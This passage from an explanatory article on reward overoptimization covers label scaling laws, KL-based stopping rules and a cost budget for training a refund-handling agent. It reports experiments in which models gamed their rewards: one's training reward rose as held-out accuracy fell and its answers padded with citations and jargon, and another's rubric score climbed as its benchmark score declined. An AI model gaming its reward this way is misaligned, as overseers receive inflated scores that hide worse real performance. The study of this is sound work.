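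Two recent experiments show how large this loss can be. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's training reward rose between steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its accuracy on a larger set had fallen by 43 percentage points, and its answers had grown longer, with more citations and legal jargon. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a medical model learned from scores based on written grading criteria. Its score on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score on the training criteria climbed to 72%.

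*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested how this depends on the number of labels by training reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The simulated teacher was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the models that learned from it had 0.6 to 4 billion. For each prompt, the learned model picked the response it scored highest out of N, and the teacher's score measured how good that choice was.

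For the smallest learned model with error-free labels, the highest true gain over all values of N closely followed a + b√(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. This curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a curve in ln M, 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The gain still grew slowly when the teacher followed the Bradley-Terry model, which changed about a third of the labels.

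The theory behind the formula treats the rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Here K is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimized policy and the original one, which measures how far optimization has moved the policy. With p = 1%, doubling the comparisons from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the limit set by the labels by only 6%, from 3.26σ to 3.46σ.

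The formula also suggests when to stop optimizing. Once K exceeds about ln(pM), increasing it further can't raise the limit, but the policy can still exploit more of the reward model's errors. Doubling the number of labels therefore justifies increasing K by at most about 0.7. When picking the best of N responses, K is about ln N − 1 for large N, so N should grow no faster than the number of labels.

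These results are less optimistic than Kong and Yang's because the assumptions differ. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the responses have unrelated rewards and the comparisons are chosen without regard to earlier answers, so active selection might do better. Their experiment used 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset, with 600 labels, covered only two prompts. Spreading those labels over more prompts might give a better reward model.

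Aouad and colleagues could see the peak because they had the teacher's true scores. A real project needs new human judgments to find it. If a newer policy's response is better than an older one's in 55% of cases, detecting this difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 780 error-free comparisons. If reviewers pick the better response only 80% of the time, they will favor the newer policy in 53% of cases, and the test will take about 2,200 comparisons.

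### A worked budget

Suppose a company wants an agent that handles refund requests and fails in no more than 3% of episodes. Its budget rests on these assumptions:

- Each episode either succeeds or fails, and the best possible policy never fails, so the failure rate equals the shortfall ε.
- The failure rate falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of training labels.
- Generalists label training episodes in 20 minutes each, at $31 an hour, and make independent errors.
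- Specialists review test episodes in one hour each, at $86 an hour, and make no errors.
- The main study chooses queries in the same way as the pilot, so any saving from active selection is already in the pilot's results.
- The main study's episodes are as easy to judge as the pilot's, and producing them costs nothing.

In the pilot, the company trains one policy on 100 labels and another on 400. Specialists test each policy on 200 episodes and find failure rates of 24% and 12%. Generalists also label 200 of the test episodes, and 80% of their labels match the specialists'. Under the assumed curve, quadrupling the labels halves the failure rate, so cutting it from 12% to 3% takes 16 times as many labels, or 6,400 in total.

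| Item | Episodes | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot training labels | 400 | 133 | $4,100 |
| Pilot tests by specialists | 400 | 400 | $34,400 |
| Measuring the generalists' accuracy | 200 | 67 | $2,100 |
| Further training labels | 6,000 | 2,000 | $62,000 |
| Three checks for overoptimization | 300 | 300 | $25,800 |
| Final check | 299 | 299 | $25,700 |
| Total | 7,599 | 3,199 | $154,100 |

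A platform fee of one third would raise the total to about $205,500. The specialists' tests and checks cost more than all the training labels, although no query bound includes them. Each check for overoptimization covers 100 episodes, which is enough to detect a collapse like the one in *Better Call Reward* but not a drop of a few percentage points.

Theory helps here mainly by giving the shape of the curve. Without it, the company would have to estimate the slope from two noisy test results. If both were off by one standard error in opposite directions, the estimate could range from about 2,000 to 112,000 labels. With the curve fixed at 1/√n, an error of one standard error in the 12% result would keep the estimate between 4,200 and 9,100 labels, and the total cost between $131,000 and $182,000.

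By these ratios, if the company used generalists who were right only 65% of the time, at the same price, it would need about 25,600 training labels and the total cost would rise to roughly $353,000. If it instead doubled the number of features that matter, it would need 12,800 to 25,600 labels.

In the final check, a policy that fails 3% of the time will probably fail about nine of the 299 episodes, which supports only the conclusion that its failure rate is below about 5.2%. Its chance of passing all 299 is about one in 9,000. Even a policy that fails 0.1% of the time has only a 74% chance of passing them all.

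Reaching 0.1% on the assumed curve would take 5.76 million training labels and cost about $60 million. But if every episode is clearly good or clearly bad, Kong and Yang's theorem implies that the number of labels needed stops growing once the target is low enough. The pilot can't show which case applies, because both are compatible with failure rates of 24% and 12%.
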